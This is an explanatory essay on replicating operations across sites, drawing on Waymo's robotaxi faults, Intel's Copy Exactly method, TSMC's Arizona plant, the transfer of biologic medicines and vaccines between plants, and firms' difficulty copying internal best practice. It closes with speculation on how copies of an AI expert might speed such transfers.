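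Staged release catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Waymo links 12 citations over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week, to the school-bus fault, which most of the fleet had at the time. If only 5% of the cars had run the August release for the first two weeks, the expected number of citations would have been 0.17, with about a 16% chance of seeing even one before the other cars got the release.

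Because incursions are rare, it is also hard to confirm that a correction has worked. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet drove roughly 22 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. It had eleven incursions in that distance, or about one per 2 million miles of all driving, freeway and otherwise. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive about 6 million miles without an incursion to show, with 95% confidence, that a new version had a lower rate. In normal service this would take about eleven days. While freeway service is suspended, the freeway miles can come only from test cars with specialists at the wheel, which will accumulate them much more slowly.

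Even 6 million miles is too few if the incursions come in clusters. The 13 in April and May happened on only three dates, probably because several cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closure. Two weeks without an incursion may therefore mean only that the cars' routes had no closure of the kind that causes the mistake. Engineers can also stage closures on a test track, as they staged bus stops in the Austin parking lot, but they have to know which details to reproduce. In Austin they could record the lights of seven buses, but the passing on 12 January also depended on a remote agent's wrong answer, which recordings of the lights would not capture.

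Identical software also spreads the consequences of a failure. If a few human taxi drivers entered a construction zone near Burlingame, nobody would suspend taxi drivers in Miami, because the mistake is not evidence of how well the Miami drivers drive. But Waymo's cars in Miami had the same software as those in California, so the company had reason to expect the same mistake in Miami.

The school-bus fault looks like a delay of some months. The flood and freeway problems had lasted at least seven months by late November, and Waymo was dealing with both mainly by avoiding storms and freeways. A robotaxi service can survive that way, but avoidance would be less useful if the difficult event were an unavoidable part of the job.

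### A good average alongside a repeated failure

Despite these failures, Waymo's injury record is very good. Besides its 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes, the company claims a 95% reduction in serious ones, according to Potter. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's earlier figures as 80% and 91%, so its advantage has held up as the fleet has grown. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

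Outside analyses of the federal crash reports are broadly favourable to Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis, described in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars. Most of the reported incidents caused no injuries. But a falling crash rate does not show whether Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, and the public depends largely on Waymo's own analysis for that comparison.

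In Waymo's comparison, the crash figures for human drivers are less certain than those for its own cars, because people often fail to report minor collisions. Comparing injury crashes, which are harder to leave unreported, reduces this problem. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about how safely the cars drive on them.

Suspending service in a storm can also improve Waymo's safety record relative to human drivers, even if its cars have become no better at handling floods. The suspension removes some dangerous hours from Waymo's record, but many people still drive through the storm, and their crashes count towards the human average. Passengers benefit from not being in a car on a flooded road, but the improved comparison should not count as evidence of driving skill.

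The three failures hardly affect the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault and no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane events, and the car in San Antonio was empty. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child may step out from behind it, but it adds to the crash rate only if the car hits someone.

Even if such a failure did cause injuries, a good average could hide it. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over some distance, one of them at a school bus. A fleet that causes ten times as many injuries as human drivers around school buses, but 82% fewer everywhere else, would cause about 28 in total, or 72% fewer. A regulator that looked only at the total would approve the fleet, though a school district would have good reason to object.

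It is unclear whether Waymo's cars drive worse than people around school buses. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that the cameras on its buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year by all drivers. Waymo's 24 in about five months are less than 1% of the total expected over that time. But its cars were probably also less than 1% of the city's traffic, so the count does not show that they drive better than people around buses.

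The district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 passings a year. Hafezizadeh attributes the improvement to fewer repeat offences since the cameras arrived and citations began. Those drivers had to be corrected one at a time, whereas Waymo can correct all its cars together. But a later release can also undo the improvement in all of them, just as the August 2025 release made them worse around school buses.

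## Chip plants: making the new site identical to the old one

Waymo can copy its driving software exactly, but it can't control each city's storms and roadworks. A chip maker can build a second plant to match its first. Intel made this a formal method in the early 1990s, after finding that an accurate recipe was not enough to make a process work in another building.

### Why a good recipe can fail in a new plant

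Chip plants, or fabs, make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines repeatedly deposit films on each wafer, print patterns with light and etch material away. Yield is the share of the product that comes out good. Line yield is the share of wafers that survive the whole process, and die yield is the share of chips on those wafers that work.

In 1998 a wafer went through 300 to 500 steps, according to an issue of Intel's *Technology Journal* (1998). If each of 400 steps independently ruins one wafer in 1,000, the line yield is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%. If each step ruins two in 1,000, the yield falls to 45%. For a yield of 90%, each step can ruin only about one wafer in 3,800. The same issue gives typical yields for 1997 of 90% for the line and 85% for the die, so about 77% of the possible chips worked. In 1975 both yields were 40%, so only 16% worked.

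The steps in a real plant affect one another. A film that is slightly too thick may do no harm until a later etching step fails to cut through it. Four hundred settings form 79,800 pairs, far too many for engineers to test them all.

Some influences on a plant's results are not in the recipe. Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, wrote in the journal that air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water had begun to affect results as chip features shrank. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Engineers wouldn't record a hose's length unless they had reason to think it mattered. This problem is more awkward than tacit knowledge, because the first plant may depend partly on features that none of its engineers has noticed.

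### Intel's Copy Exactly method

During the 1980s, Intel's competitors had higher yields and moved new processes into production faster. Whenever Intel transferred a process, its yield dropped and then slowly recovered. Employees called this pattern the "Intel U" after the shape of the graph. Chip History's *Craig Barrett*, an interview with the Intel chairman who helped end the pattern, presents the new method as essential to overtaking Japanese manufacturers.

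Intel's engineers had treated each transfer as a chance to improve the process. They bought newer machines, changed settings and fitted the process to the habits of the receiving plant. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blames such uncontrolled innovation for limiting output when Intel introduced its 1-micron process. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, and the number refers to the size of the smallest features on the chip.)

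Copy Exactly reversed the rule by requiring engineers to copy anything that might affect the process, even if they couldn't say why it mattered. That included the machines, their software and settings, the suppliers, the training, and even the diameter of each pipe and how many bends it had. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, Intel also used the same paint on the walls to keep defects down.

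Engineers disliked this. In a talk transcribed by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader recalls that staff asked for a vote on the idea. The leader agreed, but counted 21 people in the room and claimed 22 votes, enough to outvote them all.

Intel allowed exceptions only where an exact copy was physically impossible, as with Europe's different mains voltage, or where a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. For the first machine of each type in a new plant, engineers filled in a form listing every difference from the original, the risk it posed and the plan for dealing with it, and managers reviewed the form. One engineer asked whether a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line would be acceptable if the pressure was the same. Intel said no, because pressure that matches under ideal conditions may differ as the pump ages or while it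 starts up.

Engineers then compared the two plants at four levels, with a statistical test at each:

1. What goes into each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and electrical power.
2. What each step produces, such as the thickness of a film.
3. How small test structures perform after a group of steps.
4. How the finished chips perform.

If a film came out too thin, engineers had to find the input that differed from the old site's. McDonald warned against adjustments such as running the machine for longer. A longer run would correct the thickness but leave the cause in place, and it might alter something that nobody was measuring.

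### Yields before and after

McDonald's account covers several generations of Intel's technology:

| Process | Method of transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 micron | Match the finished chips, allow other changes | A brand-new plant roughly matched the development plant for about two years, then fell behind for a time. Two existing plants needed months of special effort to catch up |
| 0.8 micron | Before Copy Exactly | A reliability fault delayed one new plant by three months, and matching the yield took about a year |
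| 0.5 micron | Copy Exactly for anything affecting the process | Two new plants matched the development plant's yield, in record time |
| 0.25 micron | Copy Exactly for almost the whole plant | Matching yield from the first test wafers |

Under the older methods, each plant went through much the same learning curve on its own. With Copy Exactly, a new plant started where the development plant had got to, and all the plants then improved together.

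Copying also made faults easier to find. When a subtle problem appeared in the metal wiring of the 0.5-micron chips, engineers looked through the short list of known differences and checked for copying errors. They found two possible causes, and within a week they used a simple experiment to trace the fault to a typing mistake in a recipe. McDonald thinks the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach. With 20 differences between the plants, there would have been 20 possible causes and 190 pairs of them.

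This evidence is good but not conclusive. It comes from Intel's own engineers, the published graphs use a relative scale, and Intel was improving other things at the same time. In China Daily (2006), the analyst Richard Doherty says there is no scientific evidence that the method gives Intel an edge and that other companies "snicker a little bit" at it. Another analyst defends even the matching paint. Being new may also have helped the plants that matched from the start. At 1.0 micron, a new plant did well without Copy Exactly, while the plants that struggled were already making other products.

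### TSMC in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chip maker, is a more recent test case, although it uses its own transfer procedures. In 2020 it announced a plant near Phoenix, thousands of miles from its engineers and suppliers in Taiwan.

TSMC meant to start full production in 2024 but postponed it to 2025. Fortune (2024) attributes the delay to a shortage of people who could install advanced equipment and to problems with safety and management. TSMC brought experienced workers from Taiwan and sent newly hired American engineers there to train. It also had to reach an agreement with the construction unions, which it did in late 2023. The reported adaptations mostly concerned labour, and none changed the chip-making process.

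Trial production at the Arizona plant began in April 2024, and the yield soon matched that of a plant in Tainan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs*. TrendForce's *TSMC’s First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields Higher* (2024) reports that in October the head of TSMC's American division said the yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese plants. High-volume production started in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date.

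TSMC does not publish exact yields, and it had reason to report good news. It was due to receive $6.6 billion from the American government, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC describes the yields only as "comparable", which is the safer reading. Matching Taiwan's yields took about six months of trial production. The whole project took more than four years to reach high volume, and most of that time went on getting a working plant built.

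Despite equal yields, Arizona's chips are more expensive than the same chips from Taiwan, as Tom's Hardware reports in *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips at a higher price*. TSMC expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. The Arizona plant was nevertheless contributing to profits by July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

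Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC had finished building its second Arizona plant by October 2026 and plans volume production there for the third quarter of 2027. The original target was 2026. The plant will make 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC has made in Taiwan since late 2022. Equipment will start arriving at a third plant in September 2027. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, and an analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) put the new total at $265 billion.

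TSMC chooses to introduce new processes at home, so the gap of nearly five years between Taiwan and Arizona doesn't show how long the process takes to transfer. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, explained that a new process needs "tight integration with R&D operations". Engineers evidently still have things to learn at the first production lines, and TSMC copies the process overseas once they have learned them.

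The Arizona case is encouraging for people who expect much from copied AI skill, because the scarce resource was trained workers. If AI systems could do the work and had suitable robots, copying could supply those workers in minutes, but the building would still have to be constructed.

### Removing differences instead of learning them

Chip makers pay to remove the differences between a new site and the old one, whereas a robotaxi company can only hope that a new city resembles the old ones and then learn the differences. In the earlier example of two sites with best weights *a* and *b*, the chip makers' approach amounts to changing site B until *b* equals *a*, so that the old weights are best for both.

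The great advantage of copying everything is that nobody has to know which features matter. If engineers copy every hose, they will get the important one right, even if they never find out which one it is.

Some variation remains, even between machines of the same type in one plant, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A 5-nanometre design from TSMC needs about 81 masks, the stencils that carry the patterns. A plant may try a mask on several printing machines and then use it only on the one that gives the best results. Plants also adjust settings for individual batches or wafers. A plant can copy another's routine for measuring and adjusting, but it has to take its own measurements.

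When plants match, engineers can also more easily use what they learn at one in the others. *Transforming Manufacturing Yield Analysis with AI*, by Kalvari, Lotan and colleagues, describes an Intel system that sorts failure patterns using knowledge from all the company's plants. If two plants have the same machines, a pattern that engineers have explained in one is more likely to have the same cause in the other.

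The method works only if the owner has a new building, or one it can gut, and controls the air, water, power and materials that enter it. The owner also needs a working original to compare with, and equipment that matches the original's. Suppliers keep changing their products, so Intel has shipped older machines from Oregon to Ireland while newer versions went to Oregon, according to SemiAnalysis.

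Making a new plant identical to the old one takes, above all, money and time. A plant has about 1,200 production machines, costs over $10 billion and takes three to four years to build, according to Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023). Spending that much makes sense for a plant that will produce millions of valuable chips, but not for a corner shop.

The owner also needs authority over the site. In October 2026 TSMC was discussing a share in Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* quotes Wei as saying that "the fab has to be run by TSMC", but Musk wants Terafab to run it.

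Exact copying also slows local improvement. An engineer with a better idea has to persuade a committee, and every plant then adopts the change at about the same time. Once Intel approves a supplier's part, the supplier can't modify it, according to WikiChip. McDonald warned against using the method while a process is still in development, because it would stifle invention. He also thought mature plants should stay matched but not always identical, so that one plant could test an improvement for the rest.

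Copying also spreads faults. The new 0.5-micron plants had the same known weaknesses as the development plant, and any undiscovered weakness would have been in all of them too, much as Waymo's school-bus fault was in most of its fleet.

### Where an AI could use the same method

An AI system that controlled construction could use this method well beyond chip making, to build identical warehouses, battery factories, data centres and automated laboratories and fill them with robots that had learned their work in the first one. It might also keep the sites identical more easily than Intel did, since its instances need not share the engineers' wish to adjust things locally. But the owner would have to restrict what the instances learned at each site or keep merging the results.

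Construction, rather than copying, would then limit how soon a new plant could open. TSMC has applied for tax relief on a possible plant in Brazos County, Texas, that would start construction in 2027 and commercial production in 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Robots might build faster than people, but someone would still have to supply the equipment, and the plant would still depend on local power, water and law.

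Much valuable work happens in places that already exist. A city can repaint its lane markings to suit driverless cars, but it can't make its hills, drains and human drivers match Phoenix's. If builders replaced 2% of a country's homes each year, replacing half would take 25 years. Even if the new houses were identical, residents would fill them with different furniture, pets and clutter within a month.

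Even less can be standardized in medicine. A hospital chain can give every operating theatre the same lights, instruments and layout, which would spare a surgical robot a good deal of local learning. But patients would still differ in anatomy, age and medical history, and the robot would have to adapt to each one.

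## Biological medicines: the same process in a second plant

Drug companies also try to make a new plant match an old one, but some of their products come from living cells, which are harder to adjust precisely than machines. These products, called biological medicines or biologics, include antibodies, enzymes and many vaccines. A company can send the recipe, the cells and its best staff to a second plant and still get a slightly different medicine. It then has to find out whether the difference matters to patients.

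### Why a biologic depends on its process

An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms. Chemists can confirm that two factories make the same molecule, even by different methods, so they mainly have to look for impurities and check that the tablets dissolve properly. Antibodies are much harder to check. Efalizumab, an antibody used to treat psoriasis, has 1,330 amino acids in four chains, according to *Scientific Discussion* (2004) by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its molecule weighs about 800 times as much as aspirin's.

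A gene determines the order of a protein's amino acids, but the cells then attach branched sugars to the protein. The temperature, acidity, oxygen, nutrients and cell waste in the tank can all affect these sugars. Purification may change the mixture again by removing some versions of the protein more thoroughly than others.

The sugars are especially important in alglucosidase alfa, a drug that replaces an enzyme missing in patients with Pompe disease. The enzyme breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar, which otherwise builds up and damages their muscles. The cells that make the drug attach sugars to it at seven places, and if each place could hold any of four structures, there would be 4⁷ = 16,384 versions of the drug. *Glycoproteomics of a Single Protein* reports tens of thousands. Some of the sugars carry a chemical tag, mannose-6-phosphate, which the patient's cells need to take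 up the enzyme. A batch with too few of these tags could therefore work less well, even if it contained the right amount of the right protein.

But a measurable difference does not always affect patients. *Mannose-6-phosphate glycan for lysosomal targeting* says that the amount of this tag often determines how well such enzymes work. It also compares two drugs for a related illness, Fabry disease. One worked better in mice, possibly because it had more of the tag. A study of 34 patients found no significant difference between the drugs, though a study that small could easily miss a modest one.

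Larger tanks change the cells' surroundings even if engineers keep every setting the same. Genzyme, the company that developed alglucosidase, went from 160-litre tanks to 4,000-litre ones. A tank of the same shape with 25 times the volume is about 2.9 times as wide and has only about a third as much wall per litre to carry away heat. With the same stirring power per litre, mixing time grows roughly as the width to the power 2/3, so it roughly doubles. Cells then spend longer in patches with too little oxygen or too much acid. To restore the old mixing time, engineers would need about 8.5 times as much power per litre, which might damage the cells.

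Intel's Copy Exactly method can't solve this problem because the drug company wants the new tank to be bigger. According to *Interpretation guidance for MHRA regulatory considerations for phage therapeutic products* (2025), production of an antibody may move from a 50-litre tank to a 10,000-litre one between the first laboratory studies and the final trials.

### The steps of a transfer

Technology transfer means moving a production process to another plant and showing that it works there. For a biologic, it usually has seven steps, although companies often overlap them.

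1. In a gap analysis, engineers list the differences between the two plants in equipment, materials and test methods, and judge which could affect the product.
2. They develop a scale-down model, a small version of the process that behaves like the full-size one. Kochanowski and Malphettes (2013), in *Technology transfer and scale down model development strategy for biotherapeutics*, explain that studying the process in detail at full size is not practical.
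3. They make full-size trial batches, called engineering runs, and correct what goes wrong. For tanks above 2,000 litres, *Optimizing clarification processes in biopharmaceutical manufacturing through quality by design* (2025) recommends trying an intermediate size first.
4. In process validation, the plant makes several batches in a row by a fixed procedure, and each has to meet limits that the company set beforehand.
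5. In comparability testing, scientists compare the product with the one from the old plant.
6. In stability testing, they store samples and check them at intervals to see how long the medicine keeps.
7. Regulators review the evidence and may inspect the plant.

The comparison follows an international guideline called ICH Q5E. Comparable medicines can differ, but the manufacturer has to show that any differences do not make the medicine less safe or effective. *Clinical and regulatory perspectives on biosimilar therapies and intended copies of biologics* traces the idea to American guidance from 1996. The evidence can come from chemical analysis, tests on cells, animal studies or trials in patients. Manufacturers hope to stop at the laboratory tests, which are much quicker and cheaper than trials.

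Gap analysis, scale-down models and engineering runs mainly help engineers learn how to make the product in the new plant. Validation, comparability tests, stability tests and regulatory review mainly serve as proof, because the engineers may already believe that the medicine is right but still need evidence that will convince others. Engineers can also learn from these steps, for example when a comparability test reveals an unexpected difference.

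Successful batches alone are weak evidence that the process is reliable. After three good batches in a row, a plant's failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)), by the 95% standard used earlier for driverless cars. Regulators accept so few batches because each one yields many measurements and because the earlier studies explain why the process should work.

Process validation can be quick in the best case. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* (2025), a plan for producing a vaccine within 100 days of an outbreak, allows 8 weeks to validate the process and its laboratory tests, and calls this extremely aggressive. It assumes that the developers have already made similar vaccines, and lets them continue stability tests while showing that early results agree with those for similar products. Otherwise, stability tests can take as long as the medicine's shelf life,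 which was 24 months for efalizumab.

### Alglucosidase: one medicine or two

In 2006 European regulators approved the version of Genzyme's alglucosidase made in 2,000-litre tanks, while US regulators approved the version made in 160-litre tanks, according to Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease*. The small tanks could not supply everyone, so Genzyme reserved their output for American infants and children.

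In April 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided the products from the two tank sizes were different medicines. Genzyme (2008) disagreed, saying both were safe and effective. The 2,000-litre product already had approval in 41 countries, and about 900 people were taking it, including 138 American adults in a temporary access programme. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA calls one Myozyme different from another*, the FDA based its decision on the attached sugars, and Genzyme had to prepare a new application. In Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up*, a consultant said the decision gave an idea of how much work companies would face just to move their own products between sites.

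Genzyme had planned a trial of the 2,000-litre product in 2005, so the FDA's decision did not prompt it. In *Statistical Comments* (Kammerman, 2008), an FDA statistician reports that 90 patients received either the drug or a placebo for up to 78 weeks. By the end, patients on the drug could walk 25 metres further in six minutes than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 3 metres. Kammerman's preferred analysis gave a *p*-value of 0.035, but a check designed for the way the trial had assigned its patients gave 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial tested whether the large-scale product worked but did not test whether it matched the small-scale one.

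Comparability accounted for only part of the delay. BioPharm International's *Genzyme's Scale Issues Lumizyme Still Not Resolved* reports that Genzyme also had to deal with problems the FDA had raised in a warning letter. In 2010 the FDA approved the large-scale product under the name Lumizyme. The FDA's *Labeling* for the drug limited its use to patients aged 8 or over whose disease had started after infancy and whose heart muscle was not enlarged.

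To remove this restriction, Genzyme started a trial in babies comparing the small-scale product with one from 4,000-litre tanks. It planned to enrol 24 babies but found only four in almost two years, according to EMA's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015). On 1 August 2014, the FDA decided that the two products were comparable after all, and Genzyme stopped the trial. *FDA Expands Approval of Lumizyme to treat Pompe Disease Patients* says the agency relied on new chemical and biochemical information, supported by a study of 18 infants. Both versions came from the same cell line, according to BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* (2014).

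European regulators approved the 4,000-litre product for patients of all ages in 2009, based on physical and chemical tests. The FDA didn't lift its restriction until five years later. The European comparison was easier to pass because it was with the 2,000-litre product already on sale there, whereas the FDA's was with the 160-litre product. But Genzyme could make the 4,000-litre product throughout those five years, so the American delay was mostly due to the need to prove that it was comparable. American infants could still be treated with the 160-litre product during the delay.

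### Efalizumab: a new manufacturer

XOMA made efalizumab for the early trials, and its partner Genentech took over production during the final ones. Genentech used larger equipment and changed the formulation. According to the EMA, it also made smaller changes to suit its building and to make the process more consistent with those for its other products. Intel's engineers had made similar changes when they transferred processes between plants before Copy Exactly.

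In October 2001 the FDA asked for a study of whether the two companies' versions were equivalent. Coghill reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld that this would delay the application for approval by about six months. The study measured how much of the drug reached patients' blood, and a company spokeswoman told BioWorld that Genentech's version produced higher levels. BioCentury's *Xanelim*, which uses the drug's earlier name, describes the difference as slight. But some patients in the final trials had received XOMA's version and others Genentech's, so the result cast doubt on the trial evidence as a whole.

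An analyst told BioWorld in April 2002 that "it is a matter of when it reaches the market, not whether". The companies ran another trial, with 12 weeks of treatment and 556 patients. By September they had reported that Genentech's version was just as effective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Psoriasis Treatment Clears Key Hurdle*. They applied for approval on 23 December 2002, according to Pink Sheet's *Genentech/Xoma Raptiva Promotions Likely To Focus On Dosing Convenience* (2003). BioWorld reported that they had originally planned to apply in late 2001, so the transfer delayed the application by about a year.

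The EMA found that XOMA's and Genentech's versions had similar effects in laboratory tests but differed in their sugars and electrical charge. It concluded that they were not comparable. Although Genentech had acquired the process, the EMA relied on the trials of Genentech's version and treated XOMA's results only as supporting evidence.

Even the extra trial could not rule out rare harms. If 500 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500, or about 1 in 167, for the rate of that side effect. A manufacturing change that harmed one patient in a thousand could easily go unnoticed.

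Efalizumab and alglucosidase are well known partly because their transfers went badly, but many transfers attract no attention. *Consistency of quality attributes for the glycosylated monoclonal antibody Humira® (adalimumab)* reports that the quality of Humira, an arthritis drug first approved in 2002, stayed consistent as its manufacturer expanded production and added sites.

### Covid-19 vaccines

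The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine uses a modified chimpanzee virus grown in human cells. Before 2020, neither of its developers nor their partner, the Serum Institute of India, had made enough of this type of virus for 20,000 doses. Joe, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Manufacturing a chimpanzee adenovirus‐vectored SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccine to meet global needs*, describe how they increased production. They tested the process in a 3-litre tank in early February 2020, a 200-litre tank in April and a 1,000-litre tank in September. By July 2021 the manufacturers had released a billion doses.

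Oxford began the transfers before it had finished developing the process. Some plants ordered and tested equipment while the developers were still making changes, and the first applications for emergency approval went in while validation batches were under way. The developers also made the process easier to copy. They cut the amount of starter virus used to infect the cells in each batch by a factor of more than 30, so a single 200-litre batch of starter virus could supply the whole world. They removed a filtering step that would have been difficult in some plants and chose equipment that most plants could use.

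Travel restrictions made site visits difficult, so the plants relied heavily on shared documents, common tests and a central team. The team studied the process in detail only after commercial production had started, using samples from several plants and small laboratory models. It found better ways to grow the cells and break them open while the plants were supplying the public.

Production eventually spread to 12 countries on five continents, according to *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*. Results varied between plants. Joe and colleagues give a typical yield of more than 1,000 doses per litre, but King (2024), in *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, reports low output at the Novasep plant in Belgium. He thinks the network of more than 16 contract manufacturers strained AstraZeneca's capacity to manage transfers. Each plant's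 output also needs to be checked. The American government moved AstraZeneca's production out of a plant in Maryland because of quality problems, and contamination there forced Johnson & Johnson to discard 75 million doses of its own vaccine.

Novavax had even more trouble. It had never brought a vaccine to market and had no commercial plant when the pandemic began. It sent its process to factories in several countries, where yields were a problem and the purity of the vaccine's main ingredient differed from plant to plant. Regulators eventually approved the vaccine as made by the process established at the Serum Institute.

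Pfizer and BioNTech succeeded faster with their mRNA vaccine. They announced their partnership on 17 March 2020, received American authorization on 11 December and made about 3 billion doses by the end of 2021. One advantage was that enzymes, not living cells, make the mRNA itself. The harder step was mixing it with fats to form tiny protective particles. Engineers ran many copies of a small, working mixer in parallel instead of designing a bigger one. The liquid in each copy behaved as it had before, which avoided the problem of the larger tank.

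Pfizer also had a large skilled workforce and experience with commercial production, and it started making one of the scarce fats itself. Moderna similarly added identical production units with its contract manufacturers. It still had to delay some deliveries to Europe, which King attributes to a shortage of skilled workers.

### Process models and machine learning

Models let engineers do some learning outside the plant. Suppose a process has ten settings, each either high or low, giving 1,024 combinations. A well-designed experiment with only 32 of them can separate the effect of each setting from the effects of pairs of settings. In their cost estimates, Joe and colleagues assume that a plant with one 2,000-litre tank makes 32 batches a year, so the experiment would occupy the plant for a year. Small tanks running side by side could finish it in weeks. The 2025 review *Optimizing clarification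 processes in biopharmaceutical manufacturing through quality by design* recommends three to five more runs to confirm the results before engineers move to larger equipment.

Such planning matters more as the number of sites grows. *Implementation of a quality management system for decentralized manufacturing* (2025) applies it to cell and gene therapies that hospitals would make close to the patient. Developers first identify which properties of the treatment are most important, then run experiments to find a range of manufacturing settings that preserves them.

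Machine learning could find patterns that simpler statistics miss, such as a nutrient that matters only when oxygen is low, but data from full-size tanks are scarce. A plant makes only 32 batches a year, and a well-run plant keeps its settings nearly constant, so its records show little about the effect of changing them. Pooling the records of 16 such plants would give about 500 examples a year, and the differences between the plants, usually a nuisance, would make the data more informative.

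Simulating the fluid in a large tank could also show where it will mix badly before anyone builds the tank. Either method would help mainly by reducing the number of failed engineering runs. Neither would shorten validation unless regulators accepted predictions in place of some batches.

### What a perfect copy of the expert would change

An AI that knew everything the best process engineer knows could work at every plant at once. How much time this would save depends on the task:

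| Task | Time it took, or would take | What a copied expert could do |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the AstraZeneca process from 3 litres to 1,000 | about 7 months | Make fewer mistakes and run more experiments in parallel |
| Validating a vaccine process in an epidemic, at best | 8 weeks | Prepare the documents faster, but the plant must still make and test the batches |
| Comparing blood levels of efalizumab from two manufacturers | about 6 months | Design and analyse the study faster |
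| Testing Genentech's efalizumab in 556 patients | about 5 months, including 12 weeks of treatment | Speed up the planning and analysis, but not the treatment |
| Testing large-scale alglucosidase against a placebo | up to 78 weeks of treatment per patient | Nothing about the treatment time |
| Storing efalizumab for its full shelf life | 24 months | Nothing |

The greatest savings would come where expertise was scarce. Given suitable robots or less experienced workers to direct, copies of an AI could have filled some of Moderna's vacancies. They could also have supervised AstraZeneca's transfers without anyone having to travel. Written instructions are often not enough, according to *Voluntary licensing of long‐acting HIV prevention and treatment regimens*, which recommends practical help such as sending staff from the new plant to work at the old one. Copies could provide much of this help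 everywhere, since they would share the original AI's tacit knowledge. In discussing proposals to waive vaccine patents, Joe and colleagues stress how much central coordination their plants needed.

But copying an AI instance doesn't add any knowledge the original lacked. When Genentech enlarged the efalizumab process, no expert could have predicted with certainty which sugars the cells would attach to the antibody, so someone had to run the larger tank and measure them. Copying becomes more useful after one large plant has succeeded, because the next plant of the same size can start with those results.

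Copied expertise also can't make cells grow faster or supply missing materials. A batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine spent about six days in the production tank. Joe and colleagues estimated that the world needed more than a million litres of culture. Each 2,000-litre tank could produce 64,000 litres a year, so 16 tanks would need a year to make that much. A shortage of materials hampered Johnson & Johnson's planned production in India, and King says people attributed the shortage to American controls on supplies.

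Better engineering could increase the proof that manufacturers need. *A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes* (2026) concerns a Chinese version of the asthma drug omalizumab. The manufacturer of this version changed the nutrients and one purification step, which increased the yield fivefold, and then had to compare the new product with the old. An AI that found such an improvement every month would create a queue of comparisons. The company could test several improvements together, but it would have more trouble finding the cause if the product changed.

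Regulators would also have to decide how far to trust tests run by copies of the AI that runs the plant, since the copies would share its blind spots. Testing by an independent laboratory would reduce this risk but might take longer.

Companies can avoid some of the proof by planning ahead. The 2025 guidance on British regulators' expectations recommends establishing the full-scale process before the main clinical trials, so that the trials test the product patients will receive. An AI that could design a reliable large-scale process early would make this easier. If Genentech's version of efalizumab had been ready before the final trials began, the companies would not have needed a study to compare it with XOMA's.

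## Firms that fail to copy their own best practice

Drug companies that move a process to a second plant have to keep cells alive and satisfy regulators, but firms also struggle to copy more ordinary practices, such as a procedure for developing software, between their own units. Szulanski (1996) reports in *Exploring Internal Stickiness* that otherwise comparable units of one firm quite often differ in performance by a factor of two, and sometimes by a factor of ten. A benchmarking specialist at Xerox told him that gaps of 200 to 300% were typical.

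These figures come from Szulanski's own observations and one conversation rather than a systematic survey, but even a much smaller gap would be puzzling, because a firm's units can simply ask its best unit what it does, while a competitor has to get past secrecy and patents. Some firms have tried hard and still done badly. General Motors had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between its divisions, and IBM had limited success in spreading new methods of logistics and hardware design.

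Copies of an AI model might be much better than people at adopting each other's best practices, depending on what stops people from doing so. Managers usually blame rivalry between units, poor incentives and a reluctance to use anything "not invented here". Szulanski tested that explanation.

### Measuring a difficult transfer

Internal stickiness is the difficulty of moving a practice from one part of an organisation to another. Earlier researchers had measured it by cost, but Szulanski objected that cost is a poor measure of difficulty unless you know what the same transfer would have cost without problems. He instead counted the problems that forced people to improvise. By this measure, even an expensive transfer isn't sticky if the firm has good routines for every part of it.

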